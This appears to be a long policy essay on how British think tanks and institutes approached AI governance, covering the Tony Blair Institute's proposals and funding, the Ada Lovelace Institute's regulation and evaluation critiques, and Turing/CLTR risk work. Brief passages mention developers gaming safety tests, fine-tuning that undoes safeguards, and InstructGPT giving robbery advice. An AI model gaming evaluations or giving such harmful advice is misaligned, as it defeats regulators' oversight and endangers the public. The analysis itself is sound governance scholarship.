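AISI most closely resembles Sentinel in its testing and its hiring of technical people from AI companies. It lacks the power Sentinel would have had over those companies. AISI can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, but it cannot make the developer hand over the model or delay its release.

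Blair and Hague also set "red lines" for Sentinel, conditions without which they expected it to fail. It needed a technical expert in charge, strong security, the freedom to hire quickly and enough money to work at the cutting edge. For comparison, they cited DeepMind, which had spent about £1 billion a year. They thought it better to fund nothing than to fund something too small to matter. The Taskforce began with a tenth of DeepMind's annual spending, yet its successor has tested models from the leading companies. Examining a model costs far less than building one, so the funding condition seems to have been too strict for a testing body. It makes more sense for a laboratory that is also trying to invent new kinds of AI.

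The resemblance doesn't prove that AISI was the institute's idea. The Taskforce already existed when the June report appeared, and others were also calling for the state to test models.

### From building AI to using it

On 20 May 2024, two days before Sunak called a general election, the Tony Blair Institute published *Governing in the Age of AI*, a plan for the next government. The institute wrote it with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, signed the foreword with Blair.

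A year earlier the institute had suggested that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might prove too dangerous to develop to a high level. Now it imagined every public servant working with a team of AI helpers by 2030, and Blair and Warner called investment in AI mostly "low-risk, high-reward". These positions are compatible, because a tool that summarises letters is much less worrying than a superintelligent agent. But the institute had shifted its attention from examining AI to getting it into offices, schools and hospitals.

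The institute had also narrowed its idea of sovereignty, though it still asked for 30,000 chips. It wanted the government to train its own model for national security and to adapt or buy commercial models for most other purposes. An "AI Mission Control" in Downing Street would run the programme. Departments would have to give one another secure access to their data and would pay AI specialists at least 75% of the private-sector rate.

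One of its examples was the Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with long-term illnesses or disabilities. About 290,000 new claims were waiting. The institute calculated that if software put them in a better order and staff handled 30% more cases as a result, the backlog would disappear in ten months at an extra cost of less than £100,000. If staff handled 90% more, the backlog would disappear in three months.

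The 90% figure came from the National Crime Agency, where AI had helped analysts sort referrals about serious crime. Disability benefit claims are very different, because caseworkers need medical evidence and a claimant whom the software wrongly puts at the back of the queue may go months without money. The institute regarded such problems as solvable, and wanted a person to remain accountable for every decision and other models to check for bias. But it also wanted the National Audit Office, which checks whether public money is well spent, to change its methods so that departments would tolerate a greater risk of failure. Accepting more risk is sensible in a trial of software that summarises consultation replies, but harder to defend for a benefit that people live on.

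### Where the £37 billion comes from

The May paper's best-known claim was that AI could save the public sector £40 billion a year. In July the institute published a fuller calculation, which came to £37 billion. The July figure is the one to use because the institute showed how it calculated it.

According to the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), the public sector spent £240 billion on wages in 2022–23. The institute estimated that AI could save about a fifth of public-sector workers' time. It then left out 2.3 million people in jobs with severe shortages, such as nurses and care workers, because it assumed they would use the time to do less unpaid overtime. That reduced the saving to about a sixth of all staff time, worth £41 billion a year. Running the technology would cost about £4 billion a year in the long run, leaving a net saving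 of £37 billion a year.

The annual savings of £37 billion and £40 billion are close, but the totals for the first five years are very different. In May the institute multiplied its annual figure by five and announced the result in the press release *AI Could Save Government £200 Billion Over Five Years* (2024). In July it allowed for the time departments would need to install the systems and for the cost of new equipment, training and redundancies, which reduced the net saving over five years to £15 billion. The £37 billion a year would come only after a rollout lasting about two parliaments, which the institute called ambitious.

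The estimate of time saved is based on O\*NET, an American database that describes nearly a thousand occupations as lists of tasks. The institute thought that consulting experts on every task would take too much work, so it used GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 first classified each of 19,281 tasks by features that affect whether AI can do it. The researchers then put those classifications into another prompt and used GPT-4 to identify what kind of AI tool might do the task and estimate how much time it would save and whether it would be worth the cost. They combined the results with British survey data on who does which job.

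404 Media first reported how the institute had got its numbers, in *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the site that the institute's researchers "might as well be shaking at Magic 8 ball", a toy that gives random answers to questions.

According to PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024), the institute replied that it had written a set of rules for GPT-4 and refined them on about 200 tasks, comparing the answers with expert assessments and published studies, before applying them to the whole database. This meant writing better instructions for the existing model, although the institute described it as training its own version of ChatGPT. Blair had also told his audience that such predictions could not be precise.

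The reply answers the crudest version of the criticism, since a Magic 8 ball would not have agreed with experts on 200 tasks, but those tasks make up about 1% of the database. The full text of *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* describes a further check. The method predicted time savings of 24.7% for management analysts and 19.5% for project managers, which the institute found very close to the results of an empirical study of similar work. Both are desk jobs, but the estimate also covers physical work and machines such as advanced robots.

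*Credible Estimates and Open Science*, a more careful critique, objects that the institute did not publish enough detail for others to repeat the exercise. It also doubts that experts would have done much better. One task in the database is to compile and analyse data for environmental reports and landscaping plans. People already use software for this, and better software would change the job as well as speed it up, so it is unclear what it means to say that AI could do a given share of it.

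A more promising method is to measure people doing real work. The AI Security Institute, as AISI is now called, has designed a trial that does this. It chose work activities from the same American database, worked with specialists to turn them into tasks, and randomly assigned people to do them with or without AI. Such a trial can cover only a few activities, but it measures the time saved instead of relying on a model's estimate.

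The larger doubt is whether the time saved would reduce spending. If AI saves ten office workers half an hour a day each, the Treasury saves nothing until a manager reorganises the work and employs fewer people. The institute acknowledged this, writing that the government would have to cut the workforce by about a sixth, or roughly a million people, to achieve the full saving. *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024) puts the job losses at 1.15 million. Ministers might do better to spend the money on more nurses, but then they couldn't also use it to reduce the national debt.

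Other estimates from the period vary widely. The May paper cites one of £24 billion a year from the Institute for Public Policy Research, another think tank, and one of about £58 billion based on the government's own analysis. The Tony Blair Institute's £37 billion lies between them and is a reasonable guess at what the AI of 2024 might have saved if everything had gone well. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the estimate of what AI can do is probably too low now, but reorganising the work of a million people is no easier than it was.

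### Larry Ellison's money

Larry Ellison, founder of the American software company Oracle, has paid more than anyone else towards the institute's growth. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin report in *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair* that his foundation has given or pledged the institute at least £257 million since 2021. They put the income of British think tanks such as Policy Exchange at £4.3 million, while the institute's turnover in 2023 was $145.3 million. Oracle has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022.

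Critics accuse the institute of promoting policies that would benefit its main donor. Geoghegan and colleagues interviewed 29 current and former staff, some of whom described joint retreats with Oracle and work that felt like selling technology. One former adviser called the two organisations "inseparable" on technology policy. Awo Ablo sat on the boards of both. In February 2025 Blair interviewed Ellison by video link at a conference in Dubai. Ellison said that the National Health Service had an incredible amount of data but that the data was too fragmented. Two weeks later the institute published a paper that called Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose".

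The coincidence in Dubai is weaker evidence of Ellison's influence than it looks. Blair and Hague had already complained about fragmented health records and asked for a single national system in February 2023, so the institute didn't get the idea from Ellison's speech. He could still have influenced the institute, because his donations began in 2021. The most awkward evidence for the institute is a paper from August 2024. It found "good reasons" to build new digital health records on a system that Oracle runs, and called a system run by Palantir, Oracle's rival, a controversial option.

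The institute denies advocating for Oracle or any other supplier, and says that governments choose their own suppliers. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, who co-wrote the June 2023 report, said that there was no conflict of interest and that the donations were ringfenced. Kindora's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, an entry in a donor database, gives him some support, as it describes the foundation's recent grants, including about $70 million in 2025, as money for better government in Africa. Blair takes no salary from the institute, and his enthusiasm for technology seems sincere.

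But a donor can affect what an institute writes without dictating its papers. Money on this scale influences whom it hires and which projects grow. Two employees recalled that sections on risk began to disappear from their draft reports. Blair may well believe everything he says about AI, and Ellison may be paying for more people to hear it.

Geoghegan and colleagues do not suggest that anyone broke the law. In its *Summary of investigation* (2025), the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists concluded that the institute had not carried out unregistered consultant lobbying in the matter it examined. The lobbying law covers people who contact ministers or the most senior officials on behalf of a paying client. It barely addresses cases where a donor and an institute want the same things.

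### The institute under Labour

After Labour won the July 2024 election, the institute had better access to government than it had under Sunak. Ministers commissioned Matt Clifford to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan and published it in January 2025. The government agreed to take forward the plan's fifty recommendations, which included a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030.

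Tom Westgarth joined the small team in the technology department that worked on the plan, while the institute paid his salary. The institute had complained that the state employed too few people who understood AI, and the state was now borrowing one of the institute's staff to help fill the gap. Westgarth had helped to write both the June 2023 report, which called for a tenfold increase in computing power, and the May 2024 plan for using AI in government. His place on the team shows that the institute had a say, though it is hard to tell which recommendations were his. Clifford and many others also wanted more computing power.

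Blair told Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, in a private meeting that there was "no other route to growth" than AI, according to documents that Geoghegan and colleagues obtained. Blair also pressed him on the National Data Library, a plan to make government data easier to use, and in May 2025 Kyle told his officials to work with the institute on it. Kirsty Innes, who had contributed to the June 2023 report, later became a special adviser in Kyle's department. The government responded that it consults a wide range of people and publishes details of ministers' meetings.

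The institute's advice matches government policy most clearly in health. In May 2024 the institute proposed a single point of access to NHS data, hosted outside the NHS but kept under government control. Its director of health policy, Charlotte Refsum, then sat on a working group for Labour's ten-year plan for the NHS. The plan included a single point of access and chose Wellcome, a medical research charity outside the NHS, to host it.

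The institute has since extended its argument to local government, calling for a national service to help councils adopt AI. It estimates the possible gain in England and Wales at up to £8 billion a year, according to UKAuthority's *Tony Blair Institute bangs drum for AI in local government*. It compared the work of one council's staff with its database of 19,000 tasks and found that AI could save a million hours a year, which it valued at £30 million. This valuation, £30 an hour, again treats every hour saved as money gained.

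Gina Neff, professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, says the institute wants the NHS to outsource the work to technology companies and does not argue for building capacity within the health service. The institute has asked for more capacity in central government, including better pay for AI specialists and a great deal of public computing power. Its boldest idea in February 2023 was a public laboratory to rival OpenAI and DeepMind, but the plan it offered the next government fifteen months later did not include one.

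## The Ada Lovelace Institute: regulation, redress and public consent

In *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023, a month after Blair and Hague's second report, the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that a state-built competitor to GPT-4 would bring benefits in proportion to its cost. It thought public money might do more good where the market does little, for instance in data tools for local councils. In the institute's view, Britain mainly lacked a way to hold the people who build and use AI accountable for what it does.

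The institute defines AI safety as protecting people and society from the harms that AI systems cause, and giving them redress when protection fails. These harms include accidents, such as software that discriminates when it sifts job applications, and misuse, such as disinformation. They also include slow changes to work and politics, and supply-chain harms, such as poor conditions for the workers who help produce the systems. Under this definition, nobody can tell whether a model is safe by studying the model alone. The same AI tool for reading medical scans might be safe in a hospital with plenty of radiologists and dangerous in one where an exhausted doctor approves whatever it suggests.

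Britain manages the risks of cars with driving licences, speed limits and insurance that pays when somebody gets hurt, as well as crash tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the equivalents for AI, which meant new law, adequately funded regulators and a route to redress that ordinary people could afford.

### Coverage, capability and urgency

The government's March 2023 white paper left existing regulators to apply five principles. The institute set three tests of whether this approach could work and made 18 recommendations linked to them.

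Coverage asks whether the principles would reach the whole economy. Finance and medicines have strong regulators, but recruitment, policing, education, benefits offices and shops have a patchwork or none. The institute commissioned the law firm AWO to work through three invented cases, on the assumption that the government's plans went ahead. AWO's ratings, as the Ada Lovelace Institute reproduced them, come to this:

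| | Software that manages shifts | Biometric check for a mortgage | Chatbot advising benefits claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties before use | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Chance that a regulator prevents the harm | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Chance that the person can discover and prove it | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Can the person use that right in practice? | No | Yes | Yes |

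These are lawyers' judgements about three hypothetical cases, so they show where legal protection is weak, but not how often that weakness affects people. The mortgage applicant is the best protected, by a dedicated regulator and a free ombudsman. But even that applicant would struggle to find out that the software had gone wrong, and so might not know there was anything to complain to the ombudsman about.

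The institute also objected to a data protection bill then before Parliament. Existing law banned most fully automated decisions that seriously affected people, and the bill would have replaced much of that ban with safeguards such as a chance to contest the decision. The bill fell at the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the same rule.

Capability is about whether regulators have the powers, staff and money to do the job. The institute wanted ministers to introduce the legal duty to "have regard" to the principles, but thought it too weak on its own, because a regulator could satisfy it by saying it had considered them. It said regulators should also have to report their progress to Parliament against set targets. It asked the government to consider giving all regulators the same basic powers over AI, including the power to demand information and to set requirements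 for developers before a product goes on sale. Education regulators, for example, had no power to compel anyone to publish data.

It expected all this to cost about as much as regulating aviation or medicines, which takes tens of millions of pounds a year or more. Computer Weekly reports that the equalities regulator, in its own response, described its expected new duties on AI as unfunded and outside its business plan.

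Urgency concerns whether the rules would arrive before bad practices became established. Companies were already building foundation models into search engines and office software, so the institute asked ministers to set aside parliamentary time as soon as possible. It wanted the law to clarify who pays when AI causes harm, since large developers could otherwise use contracts to shift the risk to their smaller customers. It also wanted developers of foundation models to report to the government on what they were building.

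### A cleaner at the hospital

Suppose a contractor employs a cleaner at the imaginary hospital and uses AI software to assign shifts. The software learns from past rotas and starts giving her fewer hours because she has often turned down late shifts. She turned them down because the last bus leaves at ten. A manager approves the rota each week without studying it. The medical regulator would oversee the hospital's scan reader, but it has no say over the cleaner's hours.

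Under the law as it stood in 2023, the contractor had to consider data protection and equality before it switched the software on, but neither duty would have prevented it from doing so. The two regulators responsible cover the whole economy, and AWO thought them unlikely to step in. The worker's payslip would show that she had earned less, but not why. The ban on purely automated decisions might not help, because a manager had approved the rota. If a disability had kept her from working late, she could have taken a discrimination claim to an employment tribunal, but equality law does not cover people who cannot work late because of bus timetables. To complain about the use of her data, she would have had to bring a civil claim, which could easily cost more than the wages she had lost.

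Under the institute's proposals, she would have had a right to meaningful information about decisions made only partly by software, so she could have learned that the late shifts had counted against her. She could then have gone to an AI ombudsman, a single point of contact that would represent her interests, which a regulator has to balance against other people's. The ombudsman would have tried to resolve the complaint and sent her to the right regulator if it could not. It would also have told the government what sort of complaints it was receiving, so the government could see a pattern if hundreds of cleaners had the same problem. The institute also suggested a "backstop regulator" for parts of the economy that had no regulator.

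But an ombudsman needs a rule to apply. If an employer may lawfully give fewer hours to someone who can't work late, the cleaner gets an explanation but no extra shifts. Another of the institute's recommendations matters more to her, that ministers review people's existing rights and legislate for new ones where these are inadequate. The ombudsman proposal was also modest, since the institute asked for a pilot and did not specify whether the ombudsman's decisions would bind employers.

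The TUC, the national federation of trade unions, had lawyers draft a bill on AI and employment, with advice from a committee that included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Turing Institute and techUK. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) concludes that existing frameworks leave the harms of management by algorithm largely unaddressed, and proposes eight ways to fill the gaps.

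### The Taskforce and frontier models

The institute welcomed two government efforts on frontier safety, the Taskforce and the coming summit, though like other civil society groups it worried about who would be invited and how narrowly ministers would define safety. Its report drew on roundtables with people from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Blair Institute and DeepMind, as well as the consumer group Which? and the TUC.

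Several of its recommendations could have come from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Developers would notify the government when they began training large new models. The Taskforce would run pilot projects to track the use of computing power, test whether models gave out dangerous information such as how to make a bomb, and keep a public record of AI failures. In support, the Institute cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 96% of whom agreed that the companies should report safety incidents to the state. Reporting could begin voluntarily or by contract, and the law would make it compulsory later.

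The institute disagreed with the frontier camp about which models to cover. It wanted information about all powerful foundation models available in Britain, because "frontier" was hard to define and its meaning would keep shifting. An older model used in thousands of products can do a lot of damage even if it isn't the most capable at any task. The institute also wanted details of training data, internal audits and supply chains, which matter to people whose personal information or work went into a model.

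The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the quarrel between the frontier-risk and social-harm camps obscured their shared and reassuring need for regulators who could look "upstream", at developers. This is persuasive for incident reports and access to models, since an inspector who can demand a bias audit can also demand a test of whether a model helps with pathogens. It is less persuasive for redress, because an ombudsman might recover a cleaner's wages but nobody can compensate a country for an engineered pandemic. The government would have to prevent it.

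### What model tests can show

By May 2024 AISI had been testing models for six months, and the Ada Lovelace Institute thought AISI's approach was failing. The Ada Lovelace Institute made the case in *Safety first?* (2024), a short critique published days before the next international summit, in Seoul. It published much of the evidence that July in *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on published research and on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society.

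An evaluation gives a model questions or tasks and checks what it does. Benchmarks are evaluations that score a model on a fixed set of questions. In red teaming, another kind of evaluation, people attack a model to find its flaws. The institute accepted that both can reveal what a model can do and sometimes show that it is unsafe. They cannot prove that it is safe, because nobody can try everything that users will try. Thirteen of the 16 interviewees made this point.

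A good test result can be misleading. A company might train its model on the test questions, as Blair and Hague had also warned, or publish only favourable results. The institute gave the example of Volkswagen, which fitted millions of cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. Customers can also unintentionally undo a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised data), so the public might use a different version from the one AISI tested. And a high score on medical questions doesn't show whether a hospital's doctors will trust an AI scan reader too much.

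The last objection is strong for products but weaker for some extreme risks. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the danger depends little on which app it comes in, so the model is the right thing to test. The institute itself thought some laboratory tests valuable. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that AISI's evaluations do not aim to certify any system as safe. The criticism therefore applies more to ministers who might treat testing as a substitute for regulation than to the testers.

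The institute had better evidence for its criticism about access. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised before the Bletchley summit to let AISI examine their newest models before release. The institute cited press reports that three of the four leading developers had since failed to do so. Companies that did cooperate usually let the testers send questions to a model but not inspect the data behind it.

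The institute wanted Parliament to give AISI and the sector regulators power to compel access to models, training data and documentation. It also wanted them to be able to block releases or take products off the market, such as voice-cloning systems, which fraudsters already use. It warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, as much as the Taskforce's entire starting budget, and suggested that an industry levy might cover the cost.

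In its July study, the Ada Lovelace Institute judged that governments could best use evaluations to explore new risks, and next best to investigate a model already under suspicion. It thought evaluations least suitable as a test that a model must pass before sale, yet it still wanted regulators to be able to refuse approval. This raises the question of what a developer would have to show if no test can prove that a model is safe.

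The institute answered that approval should never rest on one test. It compared audits, evaluations, incident reports and monitoring after release to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. It also expected tests to improve once they had consequences, as they had in aviation and medicine. Tests of the scan reader could plausibly improve this way, because a trial can count the tumours that doctors miss with and without it. This is less plausible for a general-purpose model, and some of the institute's interviewees doubted that anyone could set meaningful thresholds for one. A regulator might then approve a dangerous model, or hold back one that would help the patients the Blair Institute worries about. The power to demand access is easier to defend, since it requires no threshold.

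Access has improved since then. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which took that name on 14 February 2025 according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, says it tests leading systems before their public release. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls it the only well-resourced institute of its kind. But companies still cooperate with it by choice. Ministers had promised in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that a better understanding of advanced AI would inform the rules for it. AISI has gained much of that understanding, but it still lacks the powers that the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for.

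### Two national surveys

The institute often argues that the public wants AI regulation, and its main evidence is two surveys it ran with The Alan Turing Institute. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports the first, a survey of more than 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports the second, a survey of 3,513 people across the United Kingdom from 25 October to 24 November 2024.

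The second survey used a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random, which is more reliable than asking whoever volunteers online. 62% of the 5,650 members invited took part. Interviewers telephoned 222 people who did not use the internet or preferred to talk. The researchers included extra people with low incomes or few digital skills, and extra Black and Asian people, then weighted the answers to match the population.

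In the second survey, 72% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the first. The share who wanted a way to appeal against AI decisions rose from 59% to 65%. The survey also found that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, rather than companies alone, could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

In the same survey, 91% saw facial recognition in policing as beneficial and 86% said so of software that assesses cancer risk from scans, so the public was not hostile to AI. But concern varied by ethnicity in ways that matter for the institute's argument. While 39% of the public had concerns about police facial recognition, the figure was 57% among Black people and 52% among Asian people, who also worried more about false accusations.

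The 72% figure is easy to overinterpret. Respondents could tick as many items as they liked from a list of things that might make them more comfortable with AI. Ticking "laws and regulations" involved no trade-off, and the answer doesn't show which laws they had in mind or whether they would still want them if those laws delayed a useful medical test. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats the rise of ten percentage points as only indicative, because it asked different people each time and the sample's make-up had changed. Some respondents also gave opinions on uses of AI that were new to them. Although 59% were concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, only 18% had heard of it before.

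The wording of survey questions also matters. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from an American technology think tank, reports that 56% of respondents wanted policymakers to move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. That question includes a reason to agree, as does a question about products that risk serious harm, and one person could sensibly say yes to both.

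Support for regulation extends across party lines. In *Artificial intelligence*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) examined how political orientation affects attitudes to AI. The National Centre for Social Research, which published their work, reports that about seven in ten people would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, a view shared across the political spectrum. In a further poll for the institute, 89% supported an independent regulator, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Hersey (2025) points out in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the results came out a day after the technology minister had in effect ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future.

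A minister who regulated AI would therefore probably meet little public resistance. The surveys don't measure whether a minister who didn't regulate it would lose any votes. They also don't show that the public prefers the institute's frame to the frontier one, because the questions covered particular uses of AI and harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and a power to stop dangerous products would suit both camps.

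Parker (2025) also concludes, in *Great (public) expectations* for the institute, that AI must be "safe before sale" if the public is to have confidence in it and organisations are to deploy it. This version of the argument is the most likely to appeal to a minister who cares mainly about growth. But by late 2024, 40% of the public had used a large language model for at least one everyday task, without any AI law to reassure them. Confidence may matter more where people have no choice, as when a benefits office or a hospital uses AI on them.

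### Nuffield's money and the institute's recent work

The Nuffield Foundation set up the institute and funds it. The foundation sells no AI, so nobody can accuse the institute of promoting a donor's products, as critics accuse the Blair Institute of doing for Oracle. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2023 that civil society groups funded mostly by large companies might not be independent. Its own funder has interests too, though not commercial ones. The institute's work on benefits decisions and routes to redress fits well with the foundation's other research on welfare and justice, whereas a donor preoccupied with pandemics might have wanted different research.

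The state has also paid for some of the work. Public research funders supported both surveys. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's project page, *Evaluation of foundation models*, a research programme of the culture department supported *Under the radar?*, with a note that the findings did not represent the department's views. The government therefore helped pay for criticism of its own approach. The institute also says that ministers took several ideas in the white paper, including the central team to support regulators, from a report it had published in 2021. The government listened to it on the design of the regulatory system, if not on the laws and budgets it thought the system needed.

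In May 2026 the institute published a report on how to measure whether AI governance works. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) lists the problems the institute found in the British public sector, including inconsistent reporting and little evidence that current methods of checking AI systems work. Many of those methods still rely on organisations assessing themselves and choosing what to disclose. The institute wants independent scrutiny and standard measures instead. The shortage of evidence is also a problem for its own proposals. In 2023 it urged the government to support audits and impact assessments, though it warned ministers not to overestimate what these methods could catch.

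## The Alan Turing Institute: one national institute, several positions

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute take different positions in the British argument over AI. Many of those in ethics and public policy can fairly be grouped with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which ran both of its surveys with the Turing, as a counterweight to people who warn of an AI catastrophe. The whole institute is commonly placed on that side, but its security researchers never belonged there, and in 2023 they wrote a guide to AI risk with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The grouping has also fitted the institute as a whole poorly since 2025, when ministers told it to concentrate on defence.

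### Unready regulators and the question of power

The 2022 study that found Britain's regulators short of AI expertise, coordination and resources was the work of Aitken and colleagues at the Turing.

Each of these weaknesses would cause a different problem at the imaginary hospital. A medical regulator with no AI specialists has to rely on the supplier's account of how the scan reader works. If it hires specialists who never speak to the data protection authority, each body may assume that the other has checked how the software ranks patients. And a regulator with no spare money can't investigate even when it knows what to ask.

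These findings were awkward for ministers but did not amount to opposition, since a government could accept them all and still keep its existing regulators, with more staff. The Turing was also helping to carry out the government's approach. Ritchie and colleagues record that ministers launched the AI Standards Hub with the institute as part of an effort to shape global technical standards.

David Leslie, one of the institute's ethics researchers, was much harsher about what came next. *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, which he wrote with Ashurst and fifteen others, examined the Bletchley summit and the other international initiatives of autumn 2023. The officials behind these had described frontier AI as a turning point for humanity that might lead to enormous public benefit or irreparable harm, but they produced only voluntary commitments, non-binding codes of conduct and light-touch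 national safety institutes. Leslie and his colleagues thought this response far too weak for the problem the officials had described.

Their deeper complaint was about power. While much of the discussion at Bletchley concerned unexpected capabilities and how to test for them before release, Leslie and colleagues wanted to know who sets the agenda for frontier AI, who decides when and where companies build and use it, and who gains or suffers as a result. Even if AISI tested the model underlying the hospital's software and found nothing wrong, the patients would have had no say in whether their hospital should depend on one American company, and the company could still raise its price.

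It is hard to dispute that the commitments fell short of the speeches, but less clear that the dramatic language was to blame. British governments had talked soberly about bias for the previous five years and had not produced strong protections then either. A wish to attract AI companies would explain the weak results in both periods. Many people who fear a catastrophe were also disappointed, since they too wanted binding rules. But the questions about control don't depend on what caused the weak commitments, and safety tests can't answer them.

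### A guide to risk with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in August 2023, about ten weeks before the summit. Jess Whittlestone, one of its five authors, had also helped write the AI chapter of *Future Proof*. The Turing's defence and security programme supported the research, and the paper includes a note that the views are the authors' own.

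CETaS and CLTR thought the government was sending mixed messages. Its white paper had stressed the need not to stifle investment, while the prime minister now talked about AI safety in meetings with other countries. The two organisations attributed this inconsistency to a lack of agreement about what the risks were. They warned that the confusion would let the loudest voices, often from industry, shape policy around their own commercial or ideological interests.

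They proposed sorting risks by the stage in an AI system's life at which they arise. How distant or how catastrophic a risk was would no longer decide where it belonged:

| Stage | Main risks | Example | One proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Loss of privacy, weak security, environmental damage, dangerous capabilities | Italy's privacy regulator investigated OpenAI's use of personal data in ChatGPT | Developers tell the government about their training data, computing power and test results |
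| Immediate deployment and use | Accidents, malicious use, errors in high-stakes decisions | Someone uses drug-discovery software to design toxins | The government collects and analyses reports of incidents |
| Longer-term deployment and spread | Lost jobs, discrimination, unreliable information, international instability, concentrated wealth and power | Police software learns from records of biased policing | The government tracks which jobs AI is displacing |

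This arrangement groups concerns that are often set against each other. Privacy problems and dangerous capabilities both arise during training, so an official who can demand the details of a training run can investigate either.

It also let CETaS and CLTR connect a worry about future systems to behaviour people could already observe. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, was trained to be helpful, harmless and truthful, yet it still gave detailed advice on how to commit a robbery. Researchers suspected that it had seen too few examples of harmful questions and had learned to be informative even when that caused harm. A more capable model with the same flaw might give advice on something much worse.

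#### Risks and harms

CETaS and CLTR defined risks as what people face and harms as what they experience. The same problem can be a risk for one community while another is already suffering from it. For example, medical research has concentrated on white people, so AI can be worse at spotting illness in other patients. The managers of the imaginary hospital would enter this in a register as a risk, but a patient whose disease the scan reader has missed has already been harmed.

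This is a useful correction to the habit of dividing AI's problems into present and future ones, because whether a problem has already arrived often depends on whom one asks. It helps less with extreme cases such as an AI-assisted pandemic, because no community has experienced one yet, and a government that waited for such evidence would be too late.

The two centres did criticise the frontier camp, although one of them belonged to it. They wrote that AI researchers had voiced much the same fears since 1972 and had tended to prefer forecasts and technical fixes to policies that could help people now, and that present-day harms remained "largely unaddressed". They wanted the summit to include people whom AI had already harmed and researchers who had spent years documenting the damage. Elsewhere they mentioned couriers and drivers managed by algorithm, and school students whose exam marks were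 decided by an algorithm. The five risk frameworks they considered most influential included one from the Council of Europe, based on a human rights primer that Leslie had helped to write.

#### What they wanted ministers to do

CETaS and CLTR set out three goals for policymakers. Government should be able to see how companies develop AI and what effects it has, promote good practice, and use incentives and law to make companies follow that practice. Each goal makes the next easier to reach, since officials who understand how developers work can judge which practices are worth enforcing.

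In the hospital example, the developer would have put its model on a central register, listing its purpose, training data and computing power. Independent auditors would have tested it for dangerous capabilities before release. The hospital's supplier would have assessed the likely impact on patients and then monitored the results. If the software missed tumours, an incident report would help the government see whether other hospitals had the same problem, and liability law might make the developer pay.

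Their nine main recommendations cover most of these steps. They also include watermarks for AI-generated images and training methods that protect personal data, such as federated learning, which trains a model on data held in several places without collecting it in one place. Under the recommendations, ministers would set "red lines" around critical infrastructure so that autonomous agents never control functions such as the power supply or the nuclear deterrent.

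The two centres were more tentative about compulsory measures, asking ministers only to explore licensing, registration and liability as ways to hold developers responsible. A licensing system could take many years, so they suggested starting with a register of who was training the most sophisticated language models.

The plan has some tensions. It called for the government to act at the point where a risk first arises, which suits a dangerous capability that a model acquires in training but is less suited to some kinds of bias because, as the plan acknowledged, a model may go wrong when it is used on people unlike those in its training data. The plan also listed the growing power of a few companies as a risk, yet suggested that ministers consider exempting AI developers from parts of competition law so they could cooperate on safety. A narrow exemption might do no harm, but someone would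 have to prevent it from being widened.

The more serious limitation is that CETaS and CLTR chose not to quantify or compare risks. This made it easier for people from both camps to write the paper, but it left out much of what the camps disagree about. A minister who could fund only one new team, or had time for only one bill, would have found plenty of sensible proposals in the paper but little help in prioritising them. Still, the paper is good evidence that the two frames can support many of the same powers, and that at least some of the Turing's researchers saw no need to choose between the frames.

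### Public money and a missed technology

The Turing might have led the opposition to the government's approach if its ethics researchers had spoken for the whole institute, but its finances would have made that difficult. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), its income that year was £49 million, including £22.7 million from the public research councils. Its trading company received another £14.4 million from a partnership with defence and security bodies, whose members include GCHQ, MI5 and the Ministry of Defence. These two streams of public money made up about three quarters of the institute's income, while donations came to £200,000.

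EPSRC, the science funder and one of the institute's members, provided £20.3 million of the research council money. In May 2024 it awarded the Turing £100 million over five years for core costs, subject to a review halfway through. An institute in this position can give ministers unwelcome advice, but campaigning against them would be a large risk.

A technology department spokesperson later told Packer, in *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, that the institute was independent but "heavily reliant on public funding", so it was fair for the government to have some input on its future.

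Individual researchers spoke out despite this dependence, as Leslie's article shows. But an article signed by seventeen people does not commit the institute to their view.

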